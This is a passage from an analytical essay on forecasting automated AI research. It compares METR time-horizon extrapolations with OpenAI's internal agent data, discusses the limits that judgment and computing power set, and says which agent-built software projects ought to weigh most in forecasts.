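Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts should be based on such data instead of benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

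The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. He derives the METR-based figures from a general index of AI ability instead of testing the same models directly. Researchers may delegate some impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to exclude. Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, may also be well ahead of both companies.

OpenAI's numbers still show rapid improvement. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which suggests that the time horizon at least doubled in seven months. Under METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. However, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

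In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), a separate report with the same main title, that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. That can be true even though agents fail at most tasks of four to eight hours, because they can do some tasks of a given length without doing such tasks reliably.

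Agents can be valuable without being reliable. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, which OpenAI does not pay for its own models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents. But neither figure measures research output.

### Judgment and computing power

OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgment. According to The Rundown AI, those interviewed said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Weak judgment may therefore slow automated research only briefly, although METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations shows that it is still a limit.

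Computing power could be a more lasting limit, since extra researchers are of little use if they all have to wait for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's speedup refutes the strongest version of this argument, because research went about twice as fast without hitting that limit. A shortage could still appear later. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so labs could not discover them through more small experiments. Davidson therefore moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

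Large builds provide almost no evidence about whether agents can decide which scientific questions are worth an expensive experiment. FastRender and the C compiler did not require such decisions. Even if agents wrote every program a lab needed, the lab could still run short of good ideas or chips.

### Which builds should change a forecast

Repeated attempts at the same project deserve the most weight in forecasts. Carlini gave successive Claude models roughly the same compiler project, so the improvement in results is better evidence of progress in the models than a single success would be. MirrorCode makes the same kind of comparison under controlled conditions.

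Forecasters should also watch for agents succeeding with less preparation. A new product built from a short description, with hidden tests and a full record of human hours, would be stronger evidence than another database with 46,000 ready-made tests. A build that agents kept extending for a year while customers depended on it would directly test the assumption about ordinary engineering.

Run length, line counts and the number of agents are mostly useful for publicity, since all three can rise without the product improving. A single success is also weak evidence when the company that sells the model chose the project and did not say how many attempts failed.

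The most informative event for forecasts of automated research would be an agent team getting stuck and devising its own solution. When Carlini's agents got stuck on Linux, he had to devise one for them. Agents that regularly did this themselves would be showing some of the judgment that researchers use to design experiments, and would need less of the human help that made the first builds possible.
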